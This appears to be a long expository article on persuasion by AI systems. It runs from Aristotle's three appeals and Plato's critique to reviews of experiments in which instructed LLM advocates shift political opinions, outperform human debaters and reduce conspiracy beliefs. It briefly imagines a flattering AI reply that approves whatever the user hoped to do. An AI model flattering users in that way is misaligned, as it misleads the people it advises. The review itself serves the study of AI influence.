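# Persuasion by AI systems: reasoned argument, emotional appeal and perceived character

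## Persuasion, the three classical appeals and how influence is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think, feel or do by communicating with them while leaving them able to refuse. Philosophers and teachers of public speaking debated it in ancient Greece, and psychologists have studied it experimentally since the mid-twentieth century. The speaker may now be an AI system, typically a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. People ask these systems about money, health, work and politics, and the answers change some of their opinions and decisions. In *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguished three ways a speech persuades. Reasoned argument (*logos*) gives reasons and evidence for a conclusion. Emotional appeal (*pathos*) arouses a feeling that changes how the listener judges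 or acts. Perceived character (*ethos*) is the listener's impression that the speaker is competent, honest and well-disposed toward them. Researchers still classify persuasive texts this way.

A user with £15,000 in savings might ask an AI system whether to lend £10,000 to a friend who is opening a restaurant. The system could reply with a reasoned argument: "The loan would leave you with £5,000. If you spend £2,000 a month, that covers two and a half months without income, and a new restaurant may have no cash to repay you early. I wouldn't lend it." It could make an emotional appeal: "Imagine asking for the money in a year's time and hearing that it has gone. You would dread every birthday party you both attend. Please don't lend it." Or it could rely on its perceived character: "I gain nothing whichever way you choose, and I can't tell from here how good the restaurant's prospects are.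 I do want this to go well for you. My honest view is that you shouldn't lend it."

The recommendation is the same each time, so only the means of persuasion differs. None of the replies includes a question about the user's income, the friend's business record or the terms of the loan, though the right answer depends on all three.

### Aristotle's three means of persuasion

Aristotle defined rhetoric as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion". A speaker who has that faculty can still fail to persuade, just as a good physician can treat a patient who will never recover. Aristotle set aside means that a speaker merely finds and uses, such as witnesses and written contracts, and kept those the speaker has to construct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* suggests that he arrived at exactly three because a speech involves a speaker,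 a subject and a listener, each of which can contribute to the result.

Reasoned argument takes two forms in his account, the enthymeme and the example. An enthymeme is a short deductive argument suited to a public audience. It starts from premises the listeners already accept and often leaves one unsaid. To show that Dorieus won a contest whose prize was a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that winners there get a crown. An example argues from a familiar case to a similar one. A speaker might argue that Peisistratus and Theagenes asked for bodyguards and then made themselves despots, so Dionysius, who is asking for a bodyguard, plans to do the same. In the loan case, "Don't lend it, because you couldn't manage without it" is an enthymeme, and the user supplies the rule that people shouldn't lend what they can't spare. A story about a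 cousin who lent money to a café and never saw it again is an example.

An enthymeme or an argument from example can persuade without being sound. Aristotle speaks of proof "or apparent proof", and one cousin's bad luck with a restaurant is weak evidence about restaurants in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker makes an enthymeme by picking a proposition the audience already holds, then showing that the desired conclusion follows from it. Starting from what listeners already believe makes the method persuasive, but any error in that belief carries over to the conclusion.

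Aristotle writes that emotions are feelings, accompanied by pain or pleasure, that change people in ways that affect their judgments. A juror who feels friendly towards the accused sees a small offence or none, while an angry juror sees the same conduct as a serious offence. To arouse anger, a speaker must know the state of mind of angry people, whom they get angry with and on what grounds. This assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that anger goes together with the thought that someone has slighted you undeservedly, so a speaker can produce it by getting listeners to see the facts that way. An emotional appeal can therefore rest on claims that are true or false. The imagined conversation about the missing money frightens the user only to the extent that they believe the restaurant might fail and the friendship might suffer, and they can think about how likely either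 is.

Aristotle seems to contradict himself on emotion. In his opening chapter he complains that earlier handbooks dwelt on pity and anger, and he compares working on a judge's feelings to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. In the next chapter he accepts emotion as one of the three means of persuasion. Some scholars have blamed a clumsy editor, and others think he had a different political setting in mind in each chapter. A simpler reading, which the encyclopedia also reports, is that he objects to ready-made formulae that distract from the question but allows feelings that the facts of the case bring out. If this reading is right, a speaker may legitimately appeal to fear about how this loan could go wrong, but not stir up an old grievance against the friend.

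Aristotle gives character only about fifteen lines of analysis, although he says it may almost be the most effective means of persuasion a speaker has. He divides it into practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill, which he derives from three ways advice goes wrong. Advisers may lack the sense to form a true opinion, be too dishonest to voice the true opinion they hold, or be sensible and upright but not care enough about the listener to recommend the best course. In the loan case, a system could misstate how unsecured loans work, withhold a risk because its operator earns commission on lending, or answer the literal question accurately without mentioning that a loan of £2,000 might be enough for the friend. Aristotle thinks character matters most where certainty is out of reach and opinions divide, which is true of many questions people bring to an adviser.

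Aristotle adds that the speaker must create the impression of good character through the speech itself, "not by what people think of his character before he begins to speak". A company's brand, or a notice that an AI wrote the text, would therefore fall outside his art of rhetoric, while a frank admission of uncertainty in the reply would be part of it. Users of AI systems form their impressions from both kinds of evidence, so an experiment on perceived character has to make clear which it varied. Uncomfortably, the restriction also means that the speaker must appear wise, good and well-disposed but need not be any of these things.

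### Plato's complaint and Aristotle's answer

Plato, Aristotle's teacher, had already attacked rhetoric as a whole over this gap between seeming and being. In his dialogue *Gorgias* (about 380 BC), Socrates compares rhetoric to cookery. He says that a cook pretends to know which food is best for the body, and that if a cook and a physician had to compete before a jury of children, the physician would starve. Socrates calls this flattery because "it aims at pleasure without any thought of the best". He also denies that it is an art, because a flatterer has only a knack and, unlike a physician, cannot explain why what he does works. A flattering reply to the user with the £15,000 would praise their generosity and approve whatever they already hoped to do.

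The encyclopedia's entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric* describes a further objection from Plato, that real arts have a definite subject, as medicine has health, and rhetoric has none. Aristotle used this point to defend rhetoric, comparing it with dialectic, the practice of arguing for and against any thesis by question and answer. Dialectic has no subject of its own either, but it has a method, because one can study why some arguments hold and others fail. One can likewise study why some speakers succeed, and Aristotle says that such study is what an art consists of.

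Aristotle answered the charge that rhetoric serves pleasure by listing its uses. Some audiences cannot follow an expert's proof, so even a speaker who is right has to start from what they accept. Practice in arguing both sides shows a person what the facts are and how to refute an opponent who argues unfairly. Aristotle accepted that people can misuse rhetoric, but argued that they can also misuse strength, wealth, generalship and every other good except virtue.

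This answers the complaint about method better than the complaint about aims. Knowing why a speech persuades makes rhetoric teachable without making the speaker care about the listener, and Aristotle more or less concedes the point. Instead, he reassures readers that things that are true and better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". This is an empirical claim, and he supports it only by remarking that people have a sufficient natural instinct for the truth. Plato's jury of children is a counterexample, at least if actual listeners resemble those children.

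### Advisers, advocates and what changes in the user

Plato's physician and cook might serve the same dish with different aims. A similar difference in aim separates AI advisers from AI advocates. An adviser is an AI system that a user has asked to help them decide well, while an advocate is one that someone has instructed to move a person toward a position fixed in advance. Advocacy need not be dishonest, since barristers do it openly, and it is distinct from manipulation, whose definition philosophers dispute.

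An adviser and an advocate can say the same sentence, so telling them apart requires seeing how they respond when the facts change. If the user mentions another £200,000 in a pension they can draw on, an adviser's recommendation should become less cautious, while an advocate instructed to prevent the loan would look for a different reason against it.

Most persuasion experiments with AI systems instruct the system to argue for a set position, partly because this gives researchers a direction in which to measure changes in opinion. The results show how a system can affect opinions when instructed to change them, but do not directly show how a cautious answer to an open question affects people.

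"Influence" can also mean several different things, and researchers measure them in different ways.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A person's evaluation of something | The user thinks the loan is a bad idea |
| Behaviour | What the person does | The user transfers the £10,000, or keeps it |
| Trust | A user's attitude that they can depend on a system | The user expects sound answers about money from it |
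| Reliance | Following a system's advice in a decision | The user turns the friend down because the system advised it |
| Trustworthiness | Whether the system deserves trust, given its accuracy, honesty and aims | The system describes the risks correctly and has no hidden interest in the outcome |

Users often act against their own beliefs or follow advice from systems they distrust. One user may agree that a loan is unwise and still make it out of loyalty. Another may distrust chatbots but follow one's advice because it is two in the morning and there is nobody else to ask. A trust questionnaire records how users feel about a system, and they would report just as much trust if it were fooling them, so assessing trustworthiness requires examining the system itself. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. Measuring it requires knowing both what the user did and whether the advice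 was correct, so researchers can calculate it only for decisions with a known right answer.

### Two routes to a changed opinion

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the early 1980s, describes how listeners process a message, whereas Aristotle classified what the speaker supplies. "Elaboration" means thinking through the merits of a message. People who are motivated and able to think take the central route: they examine the arguments, and their attitude follows the balance of their favourable and unfavourable thoughts. People who lack the time, interest or knowledge take the peripheral route and rely on a simple cue, such as an expert's name or the number of reasons given. The routes are the ends of a scale, and most people usually fall between them. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by careful thought last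 longer, stand up better to counterarguments and guide behaviour more reliably.

One of their early experiments, run with Rachel Goldman and published in 1981, illustrates the idea. Students heard a message in favour of a new comprehensive examination that they would have to pass to graduate. Some believed that the university might introduce it the following year, and others that it would come in ten years, after they had left. The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and the supposed source, either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. The strength of the arguments made the larger difference among students whom the examination would affect, while the prestige of the source made the larger difference among the rest. The message came from a human advocate, and the students had not asked for advice.

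Each of the three appeals can persuade by either the central or the peripheral route. A user who skims a reply with twelve bullet points and is impressed by the number of reasons has processed a reasoned argument peripherally. Character can be judged by the central route, as when a user who cannot check what the system says about insolvency law considers carefully how reliable such systems are on legal questions. Fear of ruining a friendship may act as a simple cue, or it may draw the user's attention to a real risk of the loan. It can also change how much the user thinks about the decision. Petty and Cacioppo allowed that a single feature of a message could play any of these roles, depending on the circumstances.

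Researchers cannot tell from a text alone whether listeners weighed its arguments, so they have to observe the listeners. They usually give some people strong arguments and others weak ones for the same conclusion. If both versions persuade equally well, the listeners were probably not weighing the arguments.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

An experiment on the loan case could go as follows; the figures are invented. A thousand people read about the user and the friend. A computer assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. Five hundred discuss the loan with an AI advocate that has instructions to argue against it. The other five hundred spend the same time talking to the same system about planning a garden. Everyone then rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that the user should refuse. The group that met the advocate averages 62 and the garden group averages 52:

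62 − 52 = 10

The persuasive effect is 10 percentage points. On a rating scale, this means a shift of a tenth of the scale's length, not that one person in ten changed sides. If the question had been yes or no, and 62% compared with 52% had answered "refuse", the same 10 points would mean ten more refusals in every hundred people.

Random assignment lets the researcher attribute the difference to the conversation. With groups of this size, cautious people, rich people and people who have lost money to friends are each split roughly evenly between the two. If participants had chosen whether to discuss the loan, those who did might have been worried about it from the start.

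The conversation about gardens is an active control. The comparison group also chats with an AI system, types replies and spends time before the final question, so the groups differ only in the persuasive content. People's answers can change without persuasion, so measuring the same people before and after is not enough. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, then the advocate's group rises by 12 points and the garden group by 2, perhaps because people in that group kept thinking about the question. The estimated effect of the persuasive content is then 10 points, but someone who looked only at the advocate's group would report 12.

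Chance still leaves error in the estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7 to 13. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 5 and the interval is about 0 to 20, which is too wide to distinguish a large effect from no effect.

The meaning of the 10-point difference depends on the control group. If that group chatted about gardens, the difference measures the effect of the whole conversation about the loan. To isolate the effect of the emotional appeal, the researcher needs another group that gets the same arguments without it. This is difficult because a vivid scene makes a reply longer and may add new information, including more claims that a reader could check (a higher claim density). The difference also does not show whether 62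 is a better answer than 52, or whether the effect would last until next month.

Mean agreement can be a completely misleading measure of an adviser's influence. In a hypothetical study, half the participants can easily afford to lose £10,000 and half cannot, and a good adviser helps each person see their own position. Agreement with refusing falls from 50 to 30 among those who can afford the loss and rises from 50 to 70 among those who can't, so the group's mean stays at 50. If the control group's mean is also 50, the measured persuasive effect is zero, even though the conversation moved everyone 20 points in the right direction. A study of advice therefore needs to measure how well each decision fits the person making it.

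### Labelling texts by appeal

Experiments that compare appeals, and surveys of which appeals people use, both require someone to judge which appeals a text contains. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used an LLM to do this. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" symbol to any reply that changes their mind. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Humans wrote the replies to change a stated view, so the texts are closer to advocacy than to advice.

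OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each reply by answering three true-or-false questions, one per appeal. The instructions defined *logos* as an appeal to reason through logic, evidence, statistics or causal reasoning, and *pathos* as an appeal to emotion, empathy or a sense of identification. *Ethos* covered credibility from personal experience, professional expertise or authoritative sources. A reply could receive more than one label, and more than half did. Reasoned argument appeared alone in 40.9% of replies, emotion alone in 1.0% and credibility alone in 0.2%. Argument appeared with emotion only in 25.8%, with credibility only in 15.4% and with both in 15.2%. In total, about 97% of replies in this forum contained reasoned argument, and the other two appeals almost never appeared without it.

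A single sentence can combine all three appeals. An imagined reply about the loan might say, "I'd rather upset you now than watch you lose the money and the friend, because an unsecured lender usually waits behind the bank." This gives a reason, raises a painful prospect, and presents the speaker as someone who puts the user's interests ahead of a pleasant conversation. Deleting the clause about the bank would remove the reason and make the speaker seem less competent. Even the plain arithmetic about the remaining £5,000 makes its source look careful.

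Cohen's kappa is the standard measure of how reliable the labels are. It gives the agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most possible beyond chance: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). If two people agree on 85% of items and chance alone would give 56%, kappa is 0.29/0.44, or about 0.66. Two human annotators reached this level of agreement on a sample of 100 replies. GPT-5.1 agreed with one of them at 0.57 and with the other at 0.735, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A different model, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.1 at 0.817 over the whole set. This higher figure is less reassuring than it looks because two models may share the same mistakes. Both human annotators also belonged to the research team, so the human check was not independent.

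The definitions of the appeals matter more than the coefficients. An instruction that counts citing an authority as *ethos* departs from Aristotle, who treated witnesses as evidence the speaker uses rather than creates, and limited *ethos* to the speaker's own character. Under the 2026 scheme, an AI reply that cites a central bank's figures could be labeled as appealing to credibility without giving any impression of the system's honesty or goodwill. The labels also record the type of appeal but not its quality. One of the prompt's examples of *logos* infers from the diet of the oldest man in the United States that healthy eating prolongs life.

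Chen and colleagues also compared how often each combination of appeals earned a delta. Replies with all three appeals succeeded 57% of the time, replies with emotion alone 42%, and replies with credibility alone 31%. The researchers built the sample so that half the replies were successful, so these rates don't describe the forum at large. The figure for credibility alone rests on about a dozen texts. The appeals also weren't randomly assigned. Longer replies earned more deltas and have more room for all three appeals, so length may explain some of the difference. The study's main comparison tested whether LLMs find the same replies convincing as people do. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply while playing the role of the original poster. Their kappa with the real outcomes was between 0.08 and 0.18, far below the agreement on labels. LLMs can therefore classify appeals adequately,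 but they are poor substitutes for human participants in tests of what persuades.

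## Why reasoned argument changes opinions

A message persuades by reasoned argument when its reasons and evidence change the listener's view. Nearly every Reddit reply that Chen and colleagues labelled contained some reasoning, and longer replies succeeded more often, so we cannot tell from their sample how much the reasons contributed. Measuring this requires an experiment that varies the reasons and keeps the rest of the message as constant as possible.

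Length is the easiest thing to mistake for argument. In the loan case, a system could spend 200 words saying that lending to friends is a serious decision that deserves careful thought, without giving a reason for or against the loan. "The loan would leave you with two and a half months' expenses" gives a reason in a dozen words. Smooth prose can also mislead by making a weak reason feel sounder. A persuader can also tailor the message by choosing reasons that suit the kind of person listening, such as school fees for a parent and rent for a student.

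Tailoring in this sense differs from answering what the listener has just said. If the user objects that the friend ran a café for six years, and the system explains why a restaurant in new premises could still fail, the system is only arguing and needs no profile of the user.

### Eight strategies compared

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on these questions, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political statements. Participants twice rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Between the ratings, most discussed the statement with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. In each persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight randomly assigned instructions.

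| Strategy | What the instruction asked the model to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's core moral values |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
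| Debate | Combine rhetorical devices found in UK parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Use any of the strategies above, or none |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, by any means |

The information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next most persuasive prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, although some political campaigners favor them. This may be because a model that uses its first turns to ask about the listener's views has fewer turns left to give reasons.

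The same models wrote under all eight instructions, so differences in fluency are unlikely to explain these results. The gain is also smaller than the headline figure might suggest, because models with no assigned strategy already shifted opinions by more than 8 points, and asking for evidence increased that shift by about a quarter.

To see what the information prompt changed, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Claim density here means the number of claims per conversation, true or false, rather than per hundred words. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims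 per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than ten under the others.

However, the researchers randomised the instructions but not the claims. A model told to present evidence may also write longer replies or meet objections more directly, and either could persuade. Another part of the experiment suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain the effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, and sent participants that reply. For two open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points a claim, the extra claims would account for about a third of a point. The selected replies must have been better in some other way, perhaps in their choice of claims.

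Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. In the accepted version of their paper, a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinion by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by a further 3.60. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two smaller American studies. A conversation lets the system answer objections, but it also has room for many more claims than a 200-word message, since conversations in the UK experiments averaged nine minutes. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributed.

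### Tailoring the argument to the listener

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI systems will do, added little to persuasion in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. They put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such data, and used a model that also had the data to select replies. The second and third methods also used facts such as age, education and party affiliation. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, compared with an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no method added more than 1 point. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points.

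Models without the personal data could still read and reply to everything the participant typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much background information added when the model could already respond to the individual. They don't show that answering someone's actual reasons is useless.

Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personal data by comparing models with and without it. A well-known earlier study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way, but it compared GPT-4 with human debaters. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 was the more persuasive in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about the other person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls the role of personalisation decisive, citing an 81.2% increase in the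 odds of persuasion from this work, which would raise an even chance to about 64%. Because the comparison was with humans, that figure combines the effect of having the data with the effect of being GPT-4.

Other direct tests have given mixed results. Argyle and colleagues found that messages aimed at a voter's characteristics were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested written charity appeals in two studies. Personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of the studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

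Election experiments also suggest that large effects don't require psychological finesse. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI advocates argue for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. The models relied on relevant facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy were more persuasive than talk about the candidates' personalities. These findings concern the content of the arguments. To study the effect of tailoring arguments to the listener, researchers have to control what the persuader knows about that listener.

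In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested persuaders who had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to facts bearing on its assigned preferences. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see the target's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to find these out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

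With people as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people without planning around what is in their minds, for example by using general rhetorical strategies. o3 was much better at persuading listeners than at working out what they cared about, though newer models may be better at asking them.

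### AI advocates against human experts

Until recently the evidence suggested that AI systems and humans persuade about equally well. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found no difference in effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, though AI did less to change people's intentions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only LLMs and found seven suitable studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between LLMs and humans was g = 0.02, where g is the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The 95% interval ran from −0.048 to 0.093, so neither had a detectable advantage.

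Equally persuasive messages can still change attitudes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, found that messages written by LLMs changed attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax.

Results also varied a lot between the studies behind the average, and those studies differ from later ones. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Seven of their 12 estimates came from single written messages, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A person writing a single message can take as long as they like and write as many words as the machine, so the AI system loses an advantage it has in live conversation. When the researchers analysed model, format and topic together, LLMs did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 estimates are too few for such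 an analysis to be reliable.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, staged live text conversations on ten UK policy positions. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all had the information prompt, so they were again acting as advocates. People in the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except the ordinary online workers, whose best performers received £10.

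| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers invited roughly the best tenth of the 1,154 people who started the tournament. The debaters, who also chose the issues, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers had had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of these advantages was enough to match the AI. In the first two studies, the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points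 below the AI's average.

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back with longer messages and more facts. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Measured against the AI in the same study, their deficit went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The smaller lead in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three studies.)

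The human persuaders' choice of method made little difference. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were about as persuasive as the ones that relied more on facts. This could mean that evidence persuades no better than other methods when a human presents it, or that a person typing 54-word replies can't present enough evidence for an advantage to show.

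### Claims, words and speed

The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and averaged 55 words. With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. Conversations lasted just as many turns with both versions, so keeping people talking does not explain the unrestricted AI's advantage.

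The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slower AI nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it, but only six or seven points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed reliably.

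This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters rather than the number of words, because the limits reduced both. Multiplying the average message length by the number of turns gives about 1,900 words for the unrestricted AI, 350 for the restricted AI and 280 for the coached debaters. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a new total of between four and five. The restricted AI thus made more than twice as many claims as the debaters in a similar number of words but was no more persuasive, which fits an explanation based on word count better than one based on claims.

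However, the researchers found that the number of claims predicted persuasion more strongly than the number of words when they included both in one statistical model. Neither analysis settles the question because nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping length fixed. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to read 300-word replies containing either four or twelve relevant facts.

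It is also unclear why making more claims should persuade people more. Each claim may add a little weight, as when the user in the loan case learns about the £5,000 that would remain, then about the lack of security, then about the friend's other debts. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one reason that matters to the listener, which would have the same effect as tailoring but require no knowledge of the person. Or people may take the peripheral route and treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. All three explanations predict the same correlation. They also apply only to stated opinions, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that giving information did not drive petition signing.

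### Arguments against conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of reasoned argument because psychologists have long regarded believers as resistant to correction. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which an AI was instructed to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. After brief conversations, their belief fell substantially. The AI argued for only one side, but the claims it argued against lacked good evidence.

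A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of these dialogues, changing one feature at a time. All 1,297 participants talked to GPT-4. The effect remained when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, asked people to debate it, or made its replies concise. It also remained when the AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

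The concise version helps separate the effect of argument from the effect of length, which the political experiments could not do cleanly. The version that only informed people is the closest to an adviser, although the researchers still decided in advance which belief its facts should count against. If the eight groups were of similar size, each had about 160 people, too few to rule out a small effect in the version without evidence. When participants felt persuaded, they overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but here their explanations agree with the experimental result.

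Old conspiracy theories have well-known rebuttals, which will have been in an LLM's training data. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could reduce belief in new conspiracy theories, for which hardly any rebuttals exist. They ran one experiment with 472 people 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held some conspiratorial view of the event. One group discussed that view with an AI instructed to reduce their belief in it, a second read a list of the facts then available, and a third talked to an AI about something else.

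Compared with the unrelated conversation, the dialogue reduced belief in the theory participants had described in their own words by 6.95 points on a 100-point scale in the Trump experiment and 7.48 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list of facts, it reduced belief by 5.60 and 6.48 points. The list alone therefore reduced belief by only about one point in each experiment.

The list persuaded less than the AI dialogue did, which suggests that facts alone don't explain the AI's effect. The list left readers to work out how each fact bore on their beliefs, whereas the AI could respond to the suspicion they had typed. An enthymeme also works by starting from the listener's own belief. The dialogue took more of the readers' attention too, which may explain some of the gap.

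The AI used facts and logic less when evidence was scarce. Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, and the share of the AI's sentences devoted to facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in dialogues about classic conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much remained unknown, recommended reliable sources and asked questions that invited reflection. Some of these responses also give reasons. For example, "Nobody has yet produced evidence of a second gunman" gives no new information about the gunman, but it affects how confident anyone should be. The dialogues didn't raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because no clear official explanation existed yet.

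### How long the change lasts

Most of an argument's effect fades, though some of it can last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained one month after their 2025 experiments. In September 2026, participants in the contests with human experts gave their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

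The AI still led the humans by 1.5 points, but a lead of that size after a single conversation matters much less than the immediate results suggest. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would renew the effect. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

The AI kept about 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5%, even though participants had little time to examine the AI's rapid stream of claims. The elaboration likelihood model ties lasting opinions to careful thought, so the AI's effect might be expected to fade faster than the humans'. The human figure is too uncertain to show that people thought harder about the AI's arguments, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed them.

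The conspiracy experiments also tested whether a dialogue about one event would make people less suspicious about the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on his property, and prosecutors later charged the man with attempted assassination. Participants in the earlier dialogue had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second incident. In the later experiment, the dialogue about Kirk made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about a subsequent attack on a church in Michigan. Those who had taken part in the dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracies generally, but the 95% interval, 0.1 to 6.6, barely excludes zero.

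### Are paid participants a captive audience?

Nearly all these participants were online survey workers, paid to take part in a political conversation. Outside a survey, someone who received a 294-word message about immigration policy from a stranger might well delete it. The researchers raise this serious objection themselves.

Some of their evidence shows that participants were engaged in the conversations. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two turns with their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Effects that persist for months are also hard to explain as inattentive clicking or a wish to please the researchers. In the contests with human experts, the AI's advantage appeared in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, though even people in their first session had signed up to take part.

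Having a captive audience probably helped the AI more than the human debaters in those contests, even though both sides' listeners received the same pay. The AI's lead depended on people reading about 1,900 words, while the debaters needed them to read only about 250. If real audiences skim or leave, the AI could lose more of its effect than the debaters would, so its lead over human experts could shrink along with the total effect. A campaign that sends unsolicited messages should expect results well below those in the experiments. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which people in ordinary political life may not know.

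The objection has less force against AI advice. Someone who asks whether to lend £10,000 to a friend has started the conversation and wants an answer, so an adviser can usually count on their attention. The experiments don't establish what effect a system has in that setting when it has no position to defend. Such a system might sensibly give the user three facts and ask about their income, where an advocate would make 37 claims.

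## Whether claims that persuade are good reasons

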